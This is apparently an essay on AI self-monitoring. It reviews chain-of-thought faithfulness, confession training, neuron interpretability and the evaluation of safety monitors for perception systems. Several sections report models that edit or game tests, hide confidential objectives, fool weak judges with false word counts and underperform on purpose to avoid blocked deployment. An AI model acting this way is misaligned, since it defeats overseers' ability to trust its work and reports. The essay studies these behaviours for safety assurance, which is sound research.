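|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

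The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The lenient judge counted any phrase from a set list as acknowledgement of the hint and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. Their faithfulness rates for the professor hint differed by 43 percentage points, presumably because models often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own conclusion. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the judge's criterion. Young found DeepSeek-R1 faithful in 74.8 percent of cases, whereas an earlier study had reported 39 percent. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

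Which text the overseer reads also matters. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 percent of the chains of thought and none of the answers, so a customer who saw only the answer would not know that a hint was involved.

A second type of test alters the reasoning instead of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests that omit or paraphrase a seemingly critical step. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that such tests have found signs of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models, and that other work has found models that keep generating reasoning steps long after they have settled on an answer.

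Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests are too harsh. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out, so a missing hint may mean that the account is incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to calling such accounts "unfaithful", but an account that omits the deciding factor is of little use to an accident investigator, even if everything in it is true.

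### When written reasoning is most informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that models leave the hints in these tests out of their written reasoning because the hints are so easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), its researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or brainteaser that the model could solve only by working through it in writing.

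They also avoided a flaw in multiple-choice tests, where a model may reach the hinted option by guessing. They used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

Across 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Young's, because a model passes if it works through the clue's arithmetic but lies about where the numbers came from. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting that they had used a clue, even when the clue was difficult.

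The looser standard may be enough for monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. It did almost as well on trivial clues. Part of this success may be because the problems in the clue runs were beyond the model's ability, so its reasoning may often have shown a failed attempt followed by a sudden answer, which is easy to spot. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently.

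Written reasoning is thus most informative about tasks that a model cannot do without it. METR argues that much dangerous behaviour, such as planning covert sabotage, is complex enough to require written reasoning. A simple bias, such as deferring to a professor, does not require it. Models may also learn to do more of these complex tasks without writing out their reasoning.

### Training models to confess

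A chain of thought normally reveals a model's misconduct only by accident. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to ask the model to report it. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request as usual. A further message then asks it for a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.

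Training gives the model one reward for its answer and another for its report. The reward for the report depends only on how complete and accurate the report is, and it never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to favour honesty even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that a lie in the report would fool the judge half the time. If an honest admission convinces the judge more often, say 90 percent of the time, because it can point to the line of code that cheats, then honesty is the better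 policy for the report.

In an OpenAI experiment that fits this argument, a model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the sentences and the model's report on them. The model learned to fool the judge by labeling its sentences with false word counts. Its reports still became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

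The argument is less convincing for subtle faults. If a judge cannot find the fault in an answer, it cannot easily refute a report that claims there is none, so a false report may receive as much reward as an honest one.

OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model concealed or overlooked depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11 percent if the model broke them in 40 percent of cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in 10 percent. The 4.4 percent figure also excludes false admissions, which OpenAI attributes mostly to honest confusion.

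Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a newer round of training. After the training, the model was much more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, while its reports on good behaviour changed little. An apparent exception was a test in which a high score would stop the model's deployment, which tempted it to answer badly on purpose. It often admitted that its answers were wrong but did not say why. The tests tempted the model to misbehave but gave it little reason to hide this afterwards, so the improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

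### Admissions under pressure, and false ones

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that did have a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep that objective confidential.

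The original model always denied having a secret objective, which gives an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1 percent of cases. Further questions drew out between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task. The training did not make the model less likely to carry out the objective. The model also admitted to having an objective whether or not it had succeeded, so an admission was evidence of its instructions rather than its actions. Because the objective was written in the prompt, the result does not show that a model would report an unstated aim it had picked up in training.

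Other models confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations or promoting itself. The model confessed to them on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent.

Training can also increase both kinds of admission together. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small programming model with 3 billion weights under several reward settings. Before training, the model correctly identified 66 percent of buggy code and 80 percent of correct code.

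| Result after 30 to 100 training steps | Buggy code called buggy | Correct code called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low setting | 0% | 100% |
| Middle setting | 74% | 79% |
| High setting | 93% | 45% |
| Reward for admitting bugs only | 100% | 0% |

At the extremes the model gives the same verdict on everything, so its admissions carry no information. If a developer reported only the 100 percent in the last row, the model would appear perfectly honest.

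Confession training also changes the weights that produce the answers, so it could affect the model's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model answers.

### Can a model admit only what it regards as a fault?

One objection is that a model can report only what it represents as a fault. OpenAI's error analysis partly supports this, since almost all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may answer its developers' questions honestly and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

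But a model may not have detected the fault at the time. The confession report makes it go back over each instruction, and it may then, for example, count the words in a sentence and find too few. Rechecking would not reveal the fault in a runway detector that has learned to recognise taxiways as runways, because the detector would reach the same wrong answer again.

A system that notices a problem also won't necessarily admit it. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small programming tasks with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification, but also that they would accept the work when all the tests passed. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote its code to pass the faulty one. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts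 and reported the contradiction in 238. The table shows the results for the other five models, with 120 attempts each.

| Model | Cheated | Recognised the conflict in its reasoning | Explained it clearly to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 |

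Overall, the models recognised the conflict in 97 percent of cases where they cheated, but clearly explained it in only 30 percent. Nobody had asked them to confess, and they might have explained it more often if asked.

A defender of the objection could reply that a model can recognise a conflict without regarding its own solution as a fault. The models called their approach a hack or cheating in only 34 percent of these cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a similar gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed awareness of the shortcut in 88.4 percent of the runs in which it took one, but questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1 percent and presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent.

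This reply has some merit, because the instructions strongly affect how models behave. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated, and they reported the conflict in 279 of 280 attempts. Developers can therefore get more honest reports partly by stating more clearly what counts as a violation. But Kimi K3 explained the conflict to the user in 70 cases and called its solution a hack in only 47, so a model can disclose a fault without labelling it as one in its reasoning.

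A model that has learned to report its failures can, by chance, stop reporting many of them after further training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that already reported its failures and trained it further on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times with different random choices. The model solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles across these runs, but the share of its failures that it reported ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

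The cause was not simply that some versions failed to notice their errors. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt had failed made them no more consistent than the break alone did. In other tasks the weak point was different, such as whether the model checked its answer at all.

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but this made the smallest models worse at the puzzles. Without such a safeguard, an admission rate measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next, even if both solve the same share of problems.

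## Does self-monitoring make a system understandable?

Alarms and admissions are about answers a system has already produced. A safety assessor has to judge the system before it enters service, so needs to know how it will behave in conditions it has not yet met. A self-monitor makes the system more understandable only if its signals help the assessor predict this.

### What a signal can tell an assessor

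*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written to advise the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes knowing why a product took an action from knowing the product well enough to predict what it will do. Someone can have either kind of knowledge without the other. If engineers could test every possible input, they could predict every action without knowing the reasons for any of them. Conversely, an investigator may establish that glare caused a system to miss a runway once and still not know how much glare it takes to cause a miss.

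A self-monitor's signal may indicate that an answer is probably wrong, in which conditions the system tends to be wrong, why it is wrong, or what it will do in new cases. In the table, a "sorted log" is a record of past alarms that someone has grouped by weather, light and similar conditions.

| Signal | That an answer is wrong | In which conditions | Why | What will happen in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
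| Confidence score, or disagreement between networks | Often | Only from a sorted log | No | Only in conditions like those in the log |
| Conformal prediction set | Often, with the rival answers | Only from a sorted log | No | An average error rate, if conditions stay the same |
| Check on activations | Often | Only from a sorted log | Points to a unit or layer, which rarely has a known meaning | No |
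| Learned error predictor or probe | Often | Only from a sorted log | No | Only in cases like its training data |
| Language model's self-report | Sometimes | Sometimes | Offers a reason, which may be unfaithful | No better than a well-informed outsider in most tests so far |
| Rules about weather, light and place | Sometimes | Yes | Suggests a cause | Only in conditions that the rules cover |

The report for ONR proposes three levels of understanding, matched to how critical and autonomous the product is. At the lowest level, the people responsible know how reliable the product is in its application and how its makers measured this. At the middle level, they also know the training data well enough to recognise when the product is operating outside it, and they know in outline why it made a decision. At the highest level, they can walk through past and hypothetical decisions in detail, which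 the report considered beyond most commercial products in 2021. Most self-monitors can help with the first two levels. The report also points out that people who approve a nuclear safety case need not follow the mathematics of fracture mechanics in it, so it is already normal for them not to understand every detail.

### A test for understanding

A signal improves a particular person's understanding of a system if it helps that person predict the system's failures better. To test this, an assessor should study the monitor's record on past cases and then predict failures on new ones with the monitor switched off. If it were left on, the assessor could simply repeat its alarms, and the test wouldn't show whether the assessor understood the system. A comparison group should study the same past cases with the failures marked but without the monitor's signals, because a list of failures is informative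 on its own.

Suppose a runway detector fails on 10 of 100 new approaches. An assessor who knows only the overall failure rate gives every approach a 10 percent chance of failure and gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). Another assessor has learned from the monitor's record that haze causes trouble, and predicts failure on 40 percent of hazy approaches and 2.5 percent of clear ones. If 8 of the 20 hazy approaches and 2 of the 80 clear ones fail, this assessor scores 0.0675. If the comparison group, which had only the list of failures, also scores 0.0675, then the monitor did not improve understanding.

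Researchers seldom test with people whether self-monitoring makes a system understandable. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods it calls interpretable monitoring, in which a model that people can read checks the output of a driving system. None of the studies in this group included users, so claims that such monitors help people understand a system rest mostly on the researchers' own reading of the monitors' rules.

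### Learning where a system is reliable

The best argument that self-monitoring makes a system partly understandable is that a sorted log of its alarms shows where the system performs poorly. For example, a pilot who knows that a detector is unreliable in haze understands something useful about it without knowing anything about its weights.

The map can mislead, because it shows where the monitor raised alarms rather than where the system failed. Suppose a detector is wrong on 5 percent of hazy approaches and 5 percent of approaches into low sun. If the monitor catches 80 percent of the errors in haze but only 10 percent of those in low sun, the log will record errors on 4 percent of the hazy approaches and 0.5 percent of those into low sun. An assessor would conclude that haze is eight times as dangerous, although the detector fails equally often in both. To find the errors the monitor misses,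 someone also has to check a sample of the answers it accepted.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that states the conditions directly. They ran an object detector called YOLOv5x6 on about 6,100 street photographs and noted when it missed something. For each photograph they also recorded the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast. A learning program grouped these records into clusters around typical examples, or prototypes. A new set of conditions **o** belongs to the cluster around prototype **p** to the degree

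μ(**o**) = 1 / (1 + |**o** − **p**|² / σ²)

where σ measures the cluster's spread. Membership is 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of σ, and it declines gradually, which is why such rules are called fuzzy. Each cluster has its own rule for predicting whether the detector will make a mistake.

The program found ten clusters and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other consisted of images of city streets on overcast days, also with particular values for image quality. Salvi and colleagues turned these results into an ODD specification that excludes these two sets of conditions and allows the others. A safety engineer can read the specification, question it and check it by driving down a dark street. An activation monitor might have an equally short and explicit rule, such as "raise an alarm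 if unit 212 of layer 14 exceeds 3.7", but the engineer couldn't tell from it what to look for on the road.

However, the fuzzy monitor did badly as an alarm. On new images from the allowed conditions, it caught a mistake in 1.8 percent of images and missed one in 39.7 percent. It caught none of the hazardous mistakes, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. It rejected fewer correct results than a monitor that raised alarms at random, doing so in 1.4 percent of images compared with 23.6 percent.

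Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor can improve safety without making the detector much less available, but their figures support only the claim about availability. They attribute the monitor's low catch rate to the specification, which had already excluded the worst conditions and so left fewer mistakes to catch. But the figures imply that the detector still missed something in about 41 percent of the remaining images, which left the monitor many mistakes to catch. The comparison with other monitors is also rough, because the mistakes that a monitor catches and those it misses should add up to the same total for every monitor, but these totals range from 40 to 47 percent.

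The readable specification is therefore less informative than it looks. Its "reliable" conditions are reliable only by comparison with the two it excludes. It also gives a single brightness, 18.167, for the excluded night-time images rather than a range, so a reader cannot tell whether a brightness of 20 would be acceptable. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its cluster poorly.

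Strictly speaking, this monitor is an external guard, since its only inputs in operation are the surroundings and the image. This also makes it understandable, because people have words for rain and darkness but not for most of what happens inside a network.

### Checking each case instead

Engineers can check what a network does even if nobody can understand it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that conventional assurance has to show that certain properties hold in all circumstances, which requires near-complete understanding of the design. They consider this infeasible for learned components, because engineers develop their behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples. Checking during operation is easier, because it only has to establish that the property holds in the circumstances that actually arise.

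In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software first classified her as a vehicle, alternated between "other" and vehicle for about a second, then changed to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Because of these changes, it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that slowed the car whenever an object's label kept changing might have prevented her death, and its designers would not have needed to know why the labels changed.

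Such checks shift what an assessor must understand from the network to the checker. Bloomfield and Rushby's ideal is a guard simple enough for conventional assurance, with a clear property to enforce, such as keeping an unmanned aircraft within a set block of airspace. Perception systems rarely have such a property to enforce, because they have no independent knowledge of what is in front of the camera. If the monitor reads the network's activations, an assessor who wants to rely on it in new conditions again needs to understand the network.

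Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective because it aims to minimise the trust needed in learned components. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. In its pure form, the dependability perspective gives the learned component no credit in the safety argument, while the trustworthiness perspective gives it full credit. Their main criticism of the trustworthiness perspective is that its supporters often do not realistically assess what harm is possible and how confident one must be of avoiding it.

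They see merit in both perspectives. A guard that avoids machine learning may be able to do little more than brake hard at the last second, whereas a more sophisticated one could notice danger earlier and respond less abruptly. A guard for a self-driving car also has to perceive other road users, which usually takes machine learning, so most real systems will fall between the two perspectives. A self-monitor belongs nearer the trustworthiness end, because relying on it means partly trusting signals from the learned component.

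### A second opaque component

A monitor may work as an alarm without explaining anything. If it is itself a neural network, the assessor has two networks to examine instead of one, and must also ask when the monitor will be wrong about the system it monitors. Salvi and colleagues make this criticism of earlier monitors that learned to predict when a perception system would be unreliable. They argue that the predictor was another black box, so the interpretability problem remained.

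This objection is convincing for learned error predictors but weaker for simple rules. A threshold on softmax confidence is easy to understand, but the assessor still cannot work out why the network's confidence was 0.66 on one image and 0.95 on another.

Some researchers conclude that engineers should avoid opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She criticizes the practice of using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simpler model agreed with the original in every case, it could replace the original. If it agrees in only 90 percent of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user can't be sure whether a given explanation is right.

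This dilemma applies less directly to a self-monitor, because it only has to predict when the original model is wrong, not reproduce the model's answers. But the dilemma does apply once someone presents the monitor as an explanation of how the model works.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts. Kuznietsov and colleagues likewise call the trade-off between performance and transparency "arguably, even non-existent".

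Camera images are a harder case, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin points to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, so that a person can see the comparison. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe the drawbacks of such designs for driving. Developers have to decide which concepts the network should use and often need images labelled with those concepts, and analysing even an interpretable system takes considerable expertise. That effort might be acceptable for a runway detector, which deals with one kind of object and a few well-known markings, but a car in city traffic would require much more of it.

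Regulators may ask the same question. The report for ONR notes that, under Britain's nuclear safety principles, designers should avoid complexity. It says a safety case for an AI component will very likely have to show why a simpler design without AI could not do the same job. A developer who adds a self-monitor to an opaque model would have to answer that question before regulators considered the quality of the monitor.

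### Are neural networks as opaque as they seem?

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that people cannot read a network's internal workings, and several findings from 2026 are evidence against it. People assume this partly because some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A famous one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, a theory known as superposition. They began to train additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

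In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing".

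The InceptionV1 result matters more for machine perception. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. After ordinary design improvements that left its size and training data unchanged, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If this holds for a runway detector, an activation monitor's rule about unit 212 might become a rule about, say, the neuron for painted stripes, which a safety engineer could use.

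Other research supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the units of a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

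In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John. An engineer who labelled the neuron for a monitor from those inputs alone would misunderstand its role.

The size of the advance is disputed. Cammarata's earlier project, published in 2023, found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model are interpretable. That is still a large increase, although the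 tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable have also changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Even under a strict standard, knowing what the parts do would not be enough to predict what the whole system does. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so if the sample is representative, about 92,000 of them do not have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete description of what a neuron does, since its effect may depend on which others are active with it. An assessor who knows that a neuron detects painted stripes does not yet know how much haze would stop it from responding, or what the detector would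 do then. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that progress in linking concepts to groups of neurons was still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. The new findings bring that understanding closer, but nobody has yet used them to show that a safety-critical network will rarely fail.

Readable neurons may not make every monitor readable. Many probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to be compressed and overlapping in the residual stream even if they don't overlap in the neurons.

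Readable signals can also be less accurate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. More promising for assessors, the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. This is close to testing whether a signal helps someone predict what a system will do, although planted behaviours may be easier to find than unintended faults.

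## How is a self-monitor tested?

A self-monitor may still work as an alarm even if nobody can interpret it. Testers can measure how well it works by running it on inputs with known correct answers, but the result depends heavily on what they count as a success.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Many researchers test whether a monitor can detect unusual inputs. They mix ordinary test images with images from another collection, or with blurred or brightened copies, and score the monitor on how well it separates the two groups. Such tests are easy to build because the testers know which group each image belongs to and don't need to check the monitored model's answers.

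A good score on such a test does not show that the monitor catches errors, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which brightening small photographs lowered a network's accuracy by about 13 percent but left it right more than 80 percent of the time. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would discard more than four right answers for every wrong one.

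To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues took three collections of small images and paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets came from collections that shared no classes with the original. Three contained copies of the original images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels. The last three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. Using two network designs with each pairing made 54 scenarios.

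Each scenario included a simulated perfect detector, which rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one. Even when the unusual images came from unknown classes, which the network could not label correctly, this detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most scenarios. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct answers.

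These figures probably overstate how useful the detector is, because unusual images made up a large part of each test. If only 1 percent of the images a system processes in service come from unknown classes, and it misclassifies 5 percent of the rest, then in 10,000 images it will make 100 errors on unknown classes and 495 on ordinary images. A perfect detector of unusual images would catch only the first 100, or 17 percent of all the errors.

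The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios, Outside-the-Box, which stores ranges of activations, clearly caught the largest share of errors. It did not stand out when they scored the monitors on spotting unusual images. The comparison differs somewhat from real use, because for the other five monitors they picked the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score, which can't be calculated without knowing which answers are wrong.

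Engineers usually build activation monitors from all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out is easy, and it raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

Many monitors may not measure unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some methods instead measure the network's uncertainty, and others the distance between activations. A network may be uncertain about a strip of tarmac that looks half like a runway and half like a taxiway, even if its training set was full of such strips. Larger models and more data did not remove the mismatch. This is a serious problem for finding unfamiliar images, but less so for finding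 errors, since an uncertain answer is more likely to be wrong whatever the reason for the uncertainty.

The test should include unusual images. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another, so testers should include every threat that the safety analysis has identified. They should score the monitor on how well it distinguishes the model's wrong answers from its right ones.

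### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a companion paper from the same group, proposed three measures of what a monitor does for the system around it. In the simplest version, the model is either right or wrong about each of *n* test inputs, and the monitor either accepts or rejects its answer:

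safety gain = wrong answers rejected / *n*

residual hazard = wrong answers accepted / *n*

availability cost = right answers rejected / *n*

The monitor must either reject or accept each wrong answer, so

safety gain + residual hazard = wrong answers / *n* = the model's error rate

This sum is the same for every monitor on the same model and test set, which makes it a useful check on published results.

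The general version accounts for some errors being worse than others. For a car that reads road signs, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than confusing limits of 20 and 30. The testers give every outcome a safety score and average the scores for the model alone (*S*₀), for the model with its monitor (*S*ₘ) and for a model that is always right (*S*\*). The safety gain is *S*ₘ − *S*₀ and the residual hazard is *S*\* − *S*ₘ. They add up to *S*\* − *S*₀, the hazard of the model alone.

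Suppose a model is wrong on 2 percent of 10,000 inputs. Its monitor catches 80 percent of the errors and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the right answers.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Model right | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The safety gain is 1.6 percent, the residual hazard 0.4 percent and the availability cost 4.9 percent. The monitor raises 650 alarms, of which 160, or about one in four, are true. Most alarms are false because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Improving a model can therefore reduce the share of alarms that are true. If the developers cut the model's error rate to 0.2 percent and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise 16 true alarms and 499 false ones, or about one true alarm in 32.

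Accuracy is a poor measure for such a monitor. This one is right on 94.7 percent of inputs, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 98 percent.

Reporting residual hazard alone can also mislead. A monitor that rejected half of all inputs at random would cut the residual hazard from 2 to 1 percent, but 2 percent of the answers it accepted would still be wrong. It helps to report the selective risk too, which is the error rate among accepted answers. In the example it is 40 out of 9,350, or 0.43 percent, much lower than the 2 percent under random rejection.

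### How many errors a test needs

The number of errors in a test matters more than the number of inputs, because only errors give the monitor something to catch. If a monitor misses a share *m* of errors, its chance of catching all of *k* independent errors is

(1 − *m*)^*k*

A monitor that misses 1 percent of errors has a 4.9 percent chance of catching all 300 errors in a test. If a monitor does catch all 300, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 percent. If the monitored system makes errors on 2 percent of inputs, testers need about 15,000 labelled inputs to collect 300 errors. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, they need about 150,000. If the monitor misses one error, the test must include 473 errors to support the same conclusion.

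For the model in the example, a miss rate of 1 percent would mean a residual hazard of 0.02 percent, or two accepted errors in 10,000 inputs. Testers would need about three billion inputs with no accepted errors to show in this way that the residual hazard is below one in a billion. Adding a monitor does not remove the limits on testing that Littlewood and Strigini described.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Three hundred frames from one foggy approach may all contain the same error, so counting approaches or runways is safer than counting frames.

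Testers could collect errors faster by corrupting the images, but the bound would then apply only to errors of that kind. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) found in experiments that adding examples of unrelated threats to the data used to set a monitor's alarm threshold could make the monitor worse. One likely reason is that the extra examples spread out the monitor's scores for both right and wrong answers, which makes it harder to place a threshold between them. Examples of a specific threat may help if a safety analysis has shown that the threat is relevant.

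Testers can estimate how a monitor will handle unforeseen faults by leaving some kinds of fault out of the data used to build it, then testing it on those faults. This is difficult with existing monitors for language models, because it is hard to find a failure unlike anything in their training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) therefore trained new monitors on data that excluded every example of certain failures, then tested them on those failures. Engineers could do the same for a runway detector by building its monitor without any foggy images, then testing the monitor in fog.

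### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor on the same runway detector. They took their images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, and they kept the 7,868 that met their ODD. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Images of the same runway are so alike that splitting them between the two sets would have made the validation too easy.

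The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, adapted to runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together, compared with the usual 50 percent. If the detector missed the runway or marked a false one, the whole image counted as an error.

The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position, roll, pitch and yaw with fixed limits, but could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor, an activation monitor, compared values from the detector's last layer with the ranges stored for correct detections.

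They tested all combinations on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
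| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
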